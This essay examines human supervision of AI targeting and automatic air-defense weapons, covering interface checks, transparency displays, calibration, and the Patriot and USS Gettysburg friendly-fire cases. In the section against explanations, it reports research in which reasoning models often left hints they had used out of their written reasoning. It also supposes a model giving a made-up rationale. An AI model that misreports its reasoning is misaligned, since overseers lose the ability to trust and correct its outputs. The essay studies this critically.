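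Cummings cites a 2000 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people flying a simulator made fewer errors of commission and omission, and performed better overall, when they had to justify their strategies and results. An interface can support such accountability by recording what the operator looked at and asking for a short reason for the decision, as long as somebody reads the reasons.

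The software could also require checks, refusing an approval until the operator has opened a second image or confirmed that there are no civilians nearby. But operators can complete these steps without properly checking the target. In automation experiments, some people look at the contradictory information and follow the wrong advice anyway, and operators who tick a box 80 times an hour soon do it automatically. The Nogales pilot, who was in a hurry, skipped a checklist that would have saved the aircraft.

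A better check requires an action that an inattentive operator would get wrong. The interface could show a fresh picture without the box around the recommended target and have the operator mark the target. If the mark lands on a different vehicle, the approval stops. Supervisors could also slip known false targets into the queue to measure how often operators catch mistakes, as airport X-ray systems test screeners by inserting fake images of weapons into scans of passengers' bags. The software would have to reliably keep the false targets from reaching a weapon.

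Finally, an interface can slow people down. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice on healthy meals, including one that delayed the advice. The designs reduced overreliance on the AI, but people liked the most effective ones least. Holbrook and colleagues suggest trying similar measures for decisions about killing.

None of these experiments measured the added time on a real targeting queue, but Maven's numbers allow a rough estimate. At 80 targets an hour, each takes 45 seconds. A compulsory 30-second wait would make that 75 seconds and reduce the rate to 48 an hour, still above the 30 an hour the officer managed without the software. If the officers' account of Lavender is right, the same wait would raise the time spent on each person from 20 seconds to 50.

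Whether the extra time helps depends on how operators use it. Thirty seconds with the picture before the recommendation appears gives them a chance to form their own view, while thirty seconds looking at a grayed-out accept button mostly gets them used to waiting. Delay is also practical only when the target will still be there afterward. A strike on an ammunition depot can wait half an hour for a second analyst, but a mobile launcher may drive away in that time, and a crew facing an incoming missile has no time for delay.

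## Displays that show the machine's reasoning and confidence

An operator who sees only a box, a label and a score can do little except agree or disagree with a recommendation, even with an extra half minute to review it. A transparency display adds information, such as what the system is doing, why, the predicted outcome or how uncertain that prediction is. It is meant to support calibrated trust, which means relying on the system only as much as its reliability in the case at hand justifies.

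### One recommendation in three layers

Many military experiments on these displays follow a model from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) presents the model, which sets out what an operator has to know about the machine at each of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. The first layer shows the machine's current state, its goal and the action it proposes. The second shows its reasoning, including constraints such as fuel or terrain. The third shows the outcome it predicts, the chance of success and the uncertainty in that prediction.

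Suppose that at 3:12 a.m. software recommends attacking a vehicle at a farm. The same recommendation could appear in three ways:

| Layers on the screen | What the latest layer adds | What the operator can now check |
|---|---|---|
| One | Attack the vehicle at the farm with drone 3, now 4 kilometers away | Whether the plan fits the orders |
| Two | A thermal image from 3:05 matches a tank. The 2:00 position list has no friendly troops at the farm. Drone 1 is closer but short of fuel. | Whether the image looks like a tank, and whether the list is still current |
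| Three | Arrival at 3:16. About 8 in 10 similar attacks succeed. The vehicle may have moved since 3:05. | Whether the likely result is worth the risk, and whether to look again first |

The operator has read a 2:40 message about a friendly patrol moving to the farm. A one-layer display doesn't show that the software missed this, but a second layer lets the operator see that the software relied on a list from before the patrol moved.

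In Endsley's account, each level of awareness builds on the one before. Chen and colleagues treat their layers as more independent, and suggest that an operator in a hurry might need only the first and third. But Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defense science agency, noted that nobody had tested this. At the farm, leaving out the second layer would remove the line that exposes the mistake.

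Chen and colleagues also stress that a good display won't always increase trust. If it shows that the software is unreliable, the operator should trust the software less.

A display can show the software's reasons with icons instead of text. One design makes a vehicle's icon larger the sooner the vehicle could arrive, and fades the icon if the vehicle lacks the right equipment. An operator can then see at a glance why the software did not choose the closest vehicle. Another design, which packs five kinds of evidence about trust into a single icon, seems less promising because users would have to remember too many combinations.

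### The IMPACT experiment

The best-known test of the model came from the research around IMPACT, the play-calling control station. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016), college students directed several kinds of simulated vehicles. For each mission, software recommended a plan and a backup. The students completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed the plan alone, the second added reasons, and the third added both reasons and statements of uncertainty, such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

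The recommended plan was wrong in three of every eight missions. The reasons on the screen were always accurate, but the software did not account for outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. The students received four messages before each mission, two of which mattered.

| Display | Correct plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected | All choices correct |
|---|---|---|---|
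| Plan alone | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

The first two columns of results come from Bhaskara's summary, and the last averages them, weighted by the experiment's ratio of five correct plans to three wrong ones. A student who accepted every recommendation would have scored 62.5 percent, and students who saw only the plan did barely better. Showing the reasons helped students judge both correct and wrong plans. Adding the uncertainty mostly helped them reject wrong ones, perhaps because it showed them something to check.

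The students did not take longer or report a higher workload with the fuller displays. They trusted the software's suggestions more with the fullest display than with the plan alone. Even with that display, they accepted about one in five of the wrong plans, which would be alarming if the plans were attacks.

### Later tests and why they disagree

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, repeated the experiment with a slightly different screen. Participants again performed best with the most information, and their workload did not rise, but this time they took longer to decide. All three versions of the screen included reasons, so the replication tested only the effect of adding forecasts and uncertainty. The results also appear in a review of three research programs, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy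 teaming effectiveness* (2018).

In another experiment in that review, participants guided a convoy while software suggested route changes. Suggestions alone led to complacent behavior, and adding a reason such as "Dense Fog" reduced it. Adding the age of the report, "1 hour", removed the benefit. An hour-old report of fog was ambiguous, since the fog might have cleared or thickened. In a second version, participants also had information about the alternative route, and the reasons did not help them overall, probably because they could already judge the routes for themselves.

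*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes a larger experiment, in which 131 students each chose between two vehicles on 200 missions, with 25 seconds per mission and advice that was right 75 percent of the time. When the display also showed graphs of how the software had scored each vehicle, the students accepted more of the correct advice, decided faster and found the work easier, but they were no better at rejecting wrong advice.

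The students had the evidence they needed on the screen. If the software had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, for instance, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the graph. To catch the mistake, a student had to notice the missing symbol or check the software's arithmetic. Mercado's students had an easier job because they could compare the stated reasons with a message they had just read. They also received wrong advice more often, which may have kept them more alert. Neither difference is a proven explanation, since nobody has varied them within one experiment.

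The operator's workload also matters. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a US Army study from November 2025, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues had 24 Army aviators do four tasks at once: respond to warning lights, answer radio calls, keep a moving circle on a target and manage fuel. Software could take over a task when it estimated that the aviator was overloaded. The screen sometimes explained what the software was doing and why, and sometimes showed much less.

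The fuller display increased the aviators' workload, and they understood the situation less well and were worse at predicting what would happen next. Their trust did not reliably rise. Having a choice about whether to hand over a task improved their trust more than any explanation did. Vogl and colleagues recommend sparse displays in demanding phases of flight, with explanations available on request. (A sparse display would still have to show the weapon's status, on which US rules require "transparent feedback".)

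These participants averaged about 2,600 flight hours, so inexperience doesn't explain the result. The experiment shows how much attention an explanation can take up. It gives less evidence of how many bad recommendations an explanation might help people catch, because the software was not recommending a target that might be wrong.

Reviews show the same disagreement. Bhaskara examined five studies and concluded that showing a system's reasons tends to improve performance, but that adding more information does not reliably help. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025) reported that fuller displays improved accuracy, speed, workload and trust, but that feedback meant to correct people's trust did not make them more accurate. In a meta-analysis of ten studies, however, Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi could not conclude that such displays improve performance on average.

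An average across studies may not be very useful here, since "transparency" covers everything from a weather symbol to a paragraph of text. A designer of a targeting screen would learn more from one experiment with busy officers and realistic mistakes than from another average over student tasks.

### Scores, explanations and limits

Suppose the software labels the vehicle at the farm a tank, with a score of 0.92. The score is supposed to show how likely the label is to be right. To explain the label, the display might include a heat map, a copy of the image with bright colors over the pixels that most affected the score. It might also include a note on the software's limits, such as "not tested on vehicles under camouflage nets".

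A confidence score, a heat map and a statement of the software's limits are easy to confuse, but an operator can have any one of them without the others. The score doesn't show whether the software responded to the gun barrel or to the muddy tracks behind the vehicle. The heat map might show that it responded to the barrel, but not how often such labels are right. If the vehicle is under a net, the operator can learn only from the statement of limits that the score may mean very little. The third layer of the Army model includes predictions, reliability and limitations, so a designer could easily assume that one percentage covers the whole layer.

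### What calibration means

A score is well calibrated if it matches how often the software is right. Of 100 vehicles that the software labels as tanks with a score of 0.95, about 95 should be tanks.

Suppose the software recommends 200 targets in a shift and gives 100 of them a score of 0.95 and the other 100 a score of 0.60. The operator has time to look closely at 100, and a close look always exposes a mistake. If the scores are well calibrated, about 5 recommendations in the high-scoring group and 40 in the low-scoring group are wrong. The operator checks the low-scoring group, and about 5 mistakes get through. Without scores, the operator would have to choose 100 at random and would miss about half of the 45 mistakes.

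An enemy might set out inflatable decoys and hide its real tanks under nets. If the decoys look like the tanks in the software's training pictures, the software might give them a confidence score of 0.95 and give many of the real tanks only 0.60.

| | Wrong among those scoring 0.95 | Wrong among those scoring 0.60 | Mistakes that get through with scores | Mistakes that get through without scores |
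|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-calibrated scores | 5 | 40 | 5 | about 22 |
| After the decoys appear | 40 | 10 | 40 | 25 |

Confidence scores that rank targets in the wrong order do more harm than having no scores, because they direct the operator's attention away from the machine's mistakes. Scores that are all too high by the same amount are less harmful because they still rank the targets correctly. The operator checks the right group first but may stop checking too soon.

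To test calibration, a unit can group past recommendations by confidence score and count how many in each group were right. The result holds only while conditions stay the same.

Even accurate scores may not help much. In the 2024 experiment, 67 of the 131 students also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and had learned that these labels meant its advice was right 90 and 60 percent of the time. The labels were accurate, but when the label was "somewhat", the students rejected more correct advice as well as more wrong advice. Overall, they did no better than students without the labels. Advice that is right 60 percent of the time is still usually right, so distrusting it helps only if the person then finds the mistakes.

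Showing confidence worked better in a 2006 study by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter, where pilots who saw an aid's changing confidence about icing on their aircraft were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. The aid's low-confidence advice was right only 25 percent of the time, so pilots could improve simply by rejecting it. A targeting system is unlikely to recommend many targets that are probably wrong, so its confidence scores would be more like those in the student experiment.

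The way a screen expresses the score also matters. Chen and colleagues note that the step from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, although the odds rise from 19:1 to 99:1. Wrong targets fall from one in 20 to one in 100. They also advise showing military outcomes as chances of success instead of failure, because people take bigger risks to avoid a loss. This may work for choosing a route, but on a targeting screen "95 percent tank" draws attention away from the other 5 percent, which could be a school bus. "One in 20 of these is not a tank" would be better wording.

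### The case against explanations

Explainable AI methods try to show why a machine-learning system produced a particular output. Puscas considers adding them to weapon interfaces, for example as dashboards that reveal part of the system's process. These methods could make a system easier to understand, but Puscas warns that they also add complexity, which can compromise human control.

Explanations may make wrong answers more convincing. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that people relied more on a language model's answers to factual questions when they included explanations, whether the answers were right or wrong. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found the same year that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. These were ordinary people answering quiz-like questions, not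 officers choosing targets, but the 2024 vehicle experiment also found that fuller displays made people more inclined to agree.

Explanations also take time to read. At a normal reading speed of about four words a second, a 60-word explanation takes 15 seconds. That is a third of the 45 seconds the Maven officer would have for each target, which leaves less time to look at the picture.

The most serious objection is that an explanation may not reflect how the system reached its answer. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several methods for making heat maps that explain the output of image-recognition software. They scrambled the software's internal settings, which destroyed what it had learned, but some of the methods still produced similar-looking maps. An operator who sees a tank's outline highlighted on such a map might conclude that the software had recognized the right features,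 even though the map would have looked much the same if the software had learned nothing.

Language models can write fluent explanations, which makes it harder to notice when a reason is missing. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic slipped hints to the answers into test questions. When the models had evidently used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Newer models may do better, but an operator who reads a paragraph of reasons still can't tell whether it omits the one that led to the machine's output.

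When an orchestrator uses a language model, operators could easily mistake their own assumptions for independent confirmation. For example, if an operator's order mentions "the tank at the farm", the model might call the vehicle a tank mainly because the order did, yet give an explanation that describes a turret and tracks.

### Helping people check the answer

A good reply to these objections is that a display should help people check an answer rather than persuade them to accept it. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2023 that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the recommendation. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found some support for this the same year in maze experiments, where people copied fewer wrong answers when an explanation made checking much easier than solving the maze themselves. In Kim's experiment, people relied less on wrong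 answers when the answers came with sources or the explanations contained visible inconsistencies.

Heat maps do badly by this standard. They may help engineers find faults in the software, but knowing which pixels raised the score does not tell the operator whether the vehicle is a tank. The line about the 2:00 position list does better because the operator can ask for a newer list. The thermal image is also useful, especially when shown beside pictures of tanks and farm machinery taken with the same kind of camera.

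This approach also greatly weakens the objection that the software's stated reasons may not be its real ones. If the operator confirms from a fresh image that the vehicle is a tank and from a new list that no friendly troops are nearby, it matters less why the software recommended the target. The real reasons still matter for predicting mistakes, because software that identified this tank by its muddy tracks may misidentify a tractor that leaves similar ones.

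A display's colors and layout can also influence the operator's judgment. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, the fuller display outlined in green whichever vehicle the software had scored better on each measure. This made the graphs quicker to read, but it may also have encouraged the students to agree with the software. A neutral display would use the same color for both options and put evidence against the recommendation where the operator will see it first.

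Operators also need a way to correct the reasons the display shows them. The IMPACT station lets them change the constraints that the software uses to make a plan. At the farm, the operator could enter the patrol's new position and have the software plan again. If the operator could only reject the attack, the software might recommend it again a minute later with a different drone.

Hiding the evidence until someone asks for it spares busy operators extra lines to read, but, like the hover dots on the troops' digital map, hidden evidence helps only an operator who already has a doubt. The software could instead show the evidence automatically when it detects a conflict, such as a position list more than an hour old. This would catch some mistakes, but software can't flag a conflict with information it doesn't have, and the plans in the IMPACT experiment were wrong because of missing information.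 For those cases, the operator needs a short list, always on the screen, of what the software took into account, to compare with what they know.

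## Supervising an automatic weapon and stopping it in time

A list of what the software took into account helps only if the weapon waits while the operator reads it, and an operator-supervised weapon doesn't wait. Patriot in automatic mode, for example, fires unless its crew stops it. To stop it, an operator has to notice that the weapon is about to attack something, understand what that thing is, decide that the attack would be wrong and press the right control. The time available for all this depends mostly on how fast the target is moving.

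When operators fall behind, a weapon that needs their approval for every shot lets real missiles through, while one that fires unless they veto it attacks whatever it has labeled hostile.

### A time budget

Suppose, for illustration, that a radar detects an object 15 kilometers away, closing at 300 meters a second, and the weapon has to fire before the object comes within 5 kilometers. The object covers those 10 kilometers in about 33 seconds. The software takes 8 seconds to classify it, which leaves the operator 25. If the operator needs 12 seconds per object, perhaps 2 to notice the alert, 6 to read the evidence, 2 to decide and 2 to act, there is time to review two. If three objects appear at once, the weapon will fire at the third before the operator has reviewed it.

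| Change to the example | Seconds until the weapon must fire | Tracks the operator can review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 2 |
| Software classifies in 4 seconds instead of 8 | 33 | 2 |
| Clearer screen cuts review to 8 seconds | 33 | 3 |
| Radar detects the object at 25 kilometers | 67 | 4 |
| Object moves at 900 meters a second | 11 | 0 |

Faster classification does not help here because the four seconds it saves are too few for another review. A clearer screen allows one more review. Earlier detection helps most, but it depends on the radar and the terrain. The operator formally has a veto against the fastest object but does not have enough time to use it.

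A budget like this also relies on a guess about how quickly people react, and designers have guessed badly before. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after new flight software activated when it shouldn't have. According to CSET, the NTSB found that the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed when it rated the danger of such a malfunction.

### The Tornado

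Early on March 23, 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Both crew members died. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the public summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, explains how the aircraft came to look like a missile.

The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent a friend-or-foe query and got no reply. The rules of engagement let them fire in self-defense, and they did.

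The software had chosen that symbol by comparing the object's flight path and other characteristics with stored criteria. The criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent toward the airfield. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

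The missing friend-or-foe reply also counted as evidence of a threat, although problems with both the aircraft and the battery could explain it. The Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery could send encrypted queries, but its crew had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft were using. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters through a radio relay at a neighboring battery and couldn't see the wider airspace.

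A screen that showed "no reply" along with "unencrypted codes not loaded" would have given the crew a reason to discount the missing reply. They could have checked little else. They had about a minute to decide, more than in the example above, but looking at the same symbol for longer would not have told them much.

Waiting to fire might have saved the aircraft, though, since the inquiry concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew's training, however, taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It concentrated on generic threats and not on recognizing false alarms. Calling them careless would be unfair, because a crew that waits to see whether a real anti-radiation missile changes course may die.

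It is also unclear whether this was a failure to veto. The inquiry's summary describes the crew as launching the missile, and CSET reports that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved the shot. If the Tornado was one of these, requiring approval did not protect it. Hawley calls an automated system with an inadequately trained crew "a de facto fully automated system".

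### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, some Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, so commanders could check each target again first. About ten days later, this precaution contributed to the loss of a US Navy F/A-18 fighter and the death of its pilot.

By Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer controlling the engagement from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either didn't know about the mode or forgot it in the rush. This was a mode error, because the same order would have been harmless in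 semi-automatic mode.

There was no ballistic missile to hit. As it neared the predicted position, the interceptor switched on its own seeker, which found the F/A-18.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it found there was enough evidence at the time to end the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this finding hindsight bias. The false track would have looked to the crews like the threat they were there to stop.

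The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Defense Department, compared both shootings with the number of chances for error. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles during some 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. With about 60 batteries deployed, they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With two million observations, an error rate of one in a million would be enough to produce two shootings.

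The board found that Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software were a poor match for these conditions. They suited heavy missile attacks, in which there is little time to think and most tracks are hostile. The board also blamed the poor performance of encrypted friend-or-foe equipment, which exercises had already revealed, and weak communication between air-defense systems. It recommended more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training.

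### What a stop control has to stop

Stopping an automatic weapon can mean blocking one engagement, blocking all of them or destroying a missile already in flight. An operator who recognizes one track as a friendly aircraft wants to block only that engagement, since the other tracks may be real threats. An operator who suspects the radar is faulty needs to stop all engagements.

After launch, the operator has little time to stop the interceptor. Suppose the weapon in the example above fires when the threat is 5 kilometers away, and its interceptor averages 1,000 meters a second. The interceptor and the threat close at 1,300 meters a second and meet in under four seconds. In that time, a button that destroys the interceptor, such as Patriot's "hold fire", is useful only to an operator who already doubts the target. If the weapon fired at 40 kilometers, the operator would have about half a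 minute.

The F/A-18 case shows that lifting a stop can be as dangerous as failing to use one. Standby blocked the launch but left the automatic engagement logic running, so lifting the block amounted to an order to fire. A safer design would cancel any pending engagement when an operator stops the weapon and require the operator's approval again before starting a new one.

The Army eventually added something close to this, a control named Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Like standby, it prevents automatic launches, but it avoids standby's drawbacks because operators have to consent explicitly to each engagement. Hawley calls it a step back from fully automated operations.

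A veto also has to reach the weapon. If the operator supervises it over a radio link, silence could mean that the operator has chosen not to object or that the objection never arrived. Designers can make the weapon stop firing automatically if it loses a regular signal from the console. This is sensible for an attack drone, which can break off. It is harder to accept for a gun that protects a ship, because an enemy could disarm the gun by jamming the link. For a gun like this, it is better to have the operator on board the ship.

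Even when the link works, delay reduces the time available for review. A satellite connection that adds one second in each direction would cut the 25 seconds in the example to 23, enough to review only one track instead of two.

In 2003, US forces tried both letting Patriot batteries with poor communications fire on their own and forbidding it. The battery that shot down the Tornado was poorly connected to headquarters, but the rules still let it fire in self-defense. After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force withdrew that permission and required its own authorization for every Patriot shot, so a battery that couldn't reach the Air Force couldn't fire. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a crew to ask for authorization. Patriot made no more launches in that campaign, and fortunately no more missiles came.

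### How the Navy divides control on Aegis ships

The Navy's Aegis system can do much the same things as Patriot, including firing without human input. CSET compares their settings:

| What the software does | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks objects, and people identify them | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Identifies objects | Separate rules for friend-or-foe queries, identification and removing false tracks | Automatic identification mode |
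| Picks out threats, and people fire | "Auto SM" | Semi-automatic mode |
| Fires unless a person stops it | "Auto-Special" | Automatic mode |

An Aegis crew can switch on the identification rules one at a time or together. This gives them finer control than Patriot's automatic mode, which Hawley describes as mostly all-or-none.

CSET sees a bigger difference in how the services use these settings. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and sailors help identify a track, and they can do it by hand even when the software is also doing so. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the friend-or-foe equipment may be faulty and advises having aircraft look at a contact that doesn't reply.

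The same manual adds that if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". So a crew taught to doubt the machine could still judge a contact hostile, as the Patriot software classified the Tornado. The Vincennes crew, who also had Aegis, shot down an airliner despite accurate radar data. CSET concludes that neither service's approach removes the risk, and there are too few cases to show which is safer.

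### The USS Gettysburg

The Navy's approach failed again shortly before 2 a.m. on December 22, 2024, when the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected, and another passed one or two plane-lengths behind the second jet. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

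The captain decided to fire, but the displays had shaped that decision. The Houthis, a Yemeni armed group, had been firing drones and cruise missiles at the ships, and the crew took the returning jets for cruise missiles. According to the Navy investigation quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the friend-or-foe equipment had been showing out-of-date replies, failing to display some replies and producing spiral tracks. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had also been failing.

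These faults were most dangerous because the people on duty didn't know about them. According to The Washington Times (2025), the ship's combat center changed shifts while the jets were returning, and the new operators didn't know about the friend-or-foe malfunction. The jets appeared to them as unknown contacts. A permanent warning that the equipment was unreliable would have passed that information from one shift to the next without anyone having to remember it.

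Other sources of information were also poor that night. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shooting. The radar plane overhead had radar problems. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that people aboard the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

The strike group's staff were in much the same position as a Patriot crew in automatic mode, since the cruiser would keep firing unless somebody intervened. Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The Gettysburg launched both missiles within about a minute, but the staff's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. To save the second jet, the staff would have had to understand a confused situation and issue an order in seconds. Investigators still thought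 the admiral in charge should have stopped the shot at that jet, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

The investigation put most of the blame on the captain, whose decision it called "neither reasonable nor prudent", and found that sailors across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that the investigation also faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three causes: too little training together, too little cohesion in the group, and sailors who failed to back each other up. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with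 the group.

That summary doesn't mention the equipment, which seems a serious omission. A Navy officer told reporters that the friend-or-foe software problem affected ships across the fleet, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million fixing Aegis deficiencies since the incident. Better teamwork might have exposed the false picture on the Gettysburg's screens, but other crews relied on the same software.

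### Attention and skill

Fast decisions are hard even for a fully alert operator, and operators of automatic weapons spend most of their time watching the weapon do nothing. In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defense center, wrote to Hawley's laboratory asking how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Psychologists have studied attention to rare events since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a dial in equal steps and occasionally made a double jump. His subjects missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour. A radar operator's task is worse in one respect, because the rare event may not come for months.

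A device can check that an operator is present. Many trains sound an alert that the driver must acknowledge, and brake if the driver doesn't. On a weapon, a similar device would detect that an operator had fallen asleep or left, but people can learn to press a button without thinking.

Hawley writes that operators who monitor a system but rarely control it also take longer to notice that something is wrong and to take over, and that over the years they may lose basic proficiency. The crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 is a civilian example. Ice made the speed readings inconsistent, the autopilot switched off, and the crew then stalled the aircraft amid many alerts. CSET notes the concern after the crash that automated flying had eroded pilots' ability to fly by hand when they most needed it.

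Simulators help, but the unusual situations that require a person to step in are the hardest to simulate. Hawley reports that crews in later Patriot tests still made errors like those of 2003, particularly when a test departed from the script. The job takes years to learn, and the Army routinely reassigns people, often before they have learned it.

### Training, screens or more automation

Hawley concludes that people are very poor at supervising automation and that it is often unreasonable to expect them to do it reliably. Hawley also puts more weight on expertise than on equipment. In the Armed Forces Journal article, Hawley attributes the Patriot team's problems mainly to how the whole chain of people and systems worked together, and less to the design of individual devices. The article recommends long practice on difficult cases so that crews learn when to doubt the machine.

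These two positions are in tension. If people can't stay alert for hours, training won't change that, and it can't give them more time to decide. Hawley seems aware of the problem and admits to no longer being sure what "adequately trained" means for this work. Training probably helps most with the kind of failure seen in the Tornado case, where the crew had a minute to decide but had never learned to recognize a false alarm.

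Others place the responsibility earlier, in design and procurement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper, calls the brittleness and opacity of AI weapons "upstream design problems, not operator problems". It argues that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed by the time a weapon enters service, and recommends certification before the government awards a contract. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces military accidents, including the Patriot shootings, to flaws in how armed forces buy systems and develop software.

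Hawley partly agrees, complaining that the Defense Department leaves most testing until a design is nearly impossible to change. Weapon Safe shows that a weapon in service can still gain a better control, although this one was added only after two shootings. The team was also surprised by how often a design change created a need for more training, which makes it hard to rank either design or training above the other.

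In its 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government argued instead that automation can carry out people's intentions better than they could by hand. Patriot's record against missiles supports this. According to the Defense Science Board, crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas and destroyed eight and probably the ninth, and none of the missiles did any damage. Hawley accepts that a mass attack would overwhelm people and make near-autonomous fire necessary.

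People firing by hand also make terrible mistakes. In March 2026, three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. All six crew members survived. The US military is investigating whether friendly fire also brought down an F-16 whose pilot was rescued near Oman, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US military investigates possible friendly fire incident downing F-16 fighter*.

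Much of this disagreement depends on what is in the sky. Suppose six tracks arrive together, the software labels all of them hostile, and the operator has time to review two, chosen at random, and judges both correctly. On average:

| | Five missiles and one friendly aircraft | One missile and five friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Veto: friendly aircraft attacked | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| Veto: missiles let through | 0 | 0 |
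| Approval: friendly aircraft attacked | 0 | 0 |
| Approval: missiles let through | 3.3 | 0.7 |

A commander might reasonably choose automatic fire under the conditions in the left-hand column, but should not under those in the right-hand column. Conditions in the Iraq campaign were far beyond those in the right-hand column, yet Patriot's default setting suited those in the left.

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. At that altitude there was little risk of hitting friendly aircraft. Patriot works in crowded lower airspace, and the Army's first guidance was not to use the automatic mode at all. The guidance changed after crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

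The Defense Science Board expected future wars to bring missiles and aircraft at the same time, when neither setting would suit every track. A compromise that allows automatic fire only against ballistic missiles and requires approval for everything else would still leave aircraft at risk from false missile tracks. The batteries that shot down the F/A-18 were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the target on their screens was a missile that didn't exist.

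## Rules and tests for weapon interfaces

In the F/A-18 case, an officer ordered launchers to "ready" without realizing that one would then fire by itself. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and replaced in 2023, now requires operator interfaces that make such surprises less likely. Its interface rules are short and general, so their effect depends heavily on how the department tests interfaces against them.

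### Three requirements

The 2023 directive from the Department of Defense sets three requirements for the operator interfaces of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems:

- The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", for example by clearly indicating which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform.
- It must provide "transparent feedback on system status".
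- It must provide clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate the system's functions.

The example of who does what is the most useful part, because crews in several accidents were wrong about this. A Patriot console could follow it by showing "Automatic: will fire at ballistic missiles unless you stop it" beside the launcher status.

The word "trained" makes the requirement easier to meet. Assuming some training is fair, since a missile battery is too complex to operate without it. But a confusing screen could pass if its designers assume months of practice that crews never get. The directive tries to prevent this by requiring the services to certify that operators have been trained, though Hawley's doubts about what counts as adequate training apply here too.

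"Status" is also vague, because the Gettysburg's screens could have correctly shown that the friend-or-foe equipment was on while some of its replies were out of date. The rule on deactivation also doesn't require that a function be safe to switch back on, which was the problem in the F/A-18 case.

### The 2012 and 2023 wording

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable to trained operators | Required, with no example | Required, with the example of who does what |
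| Feedback on status | "Traceable" | "Transparent" |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other "environmental and operational constraints" |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft must not select new targets by themselves | No equivalent clause |
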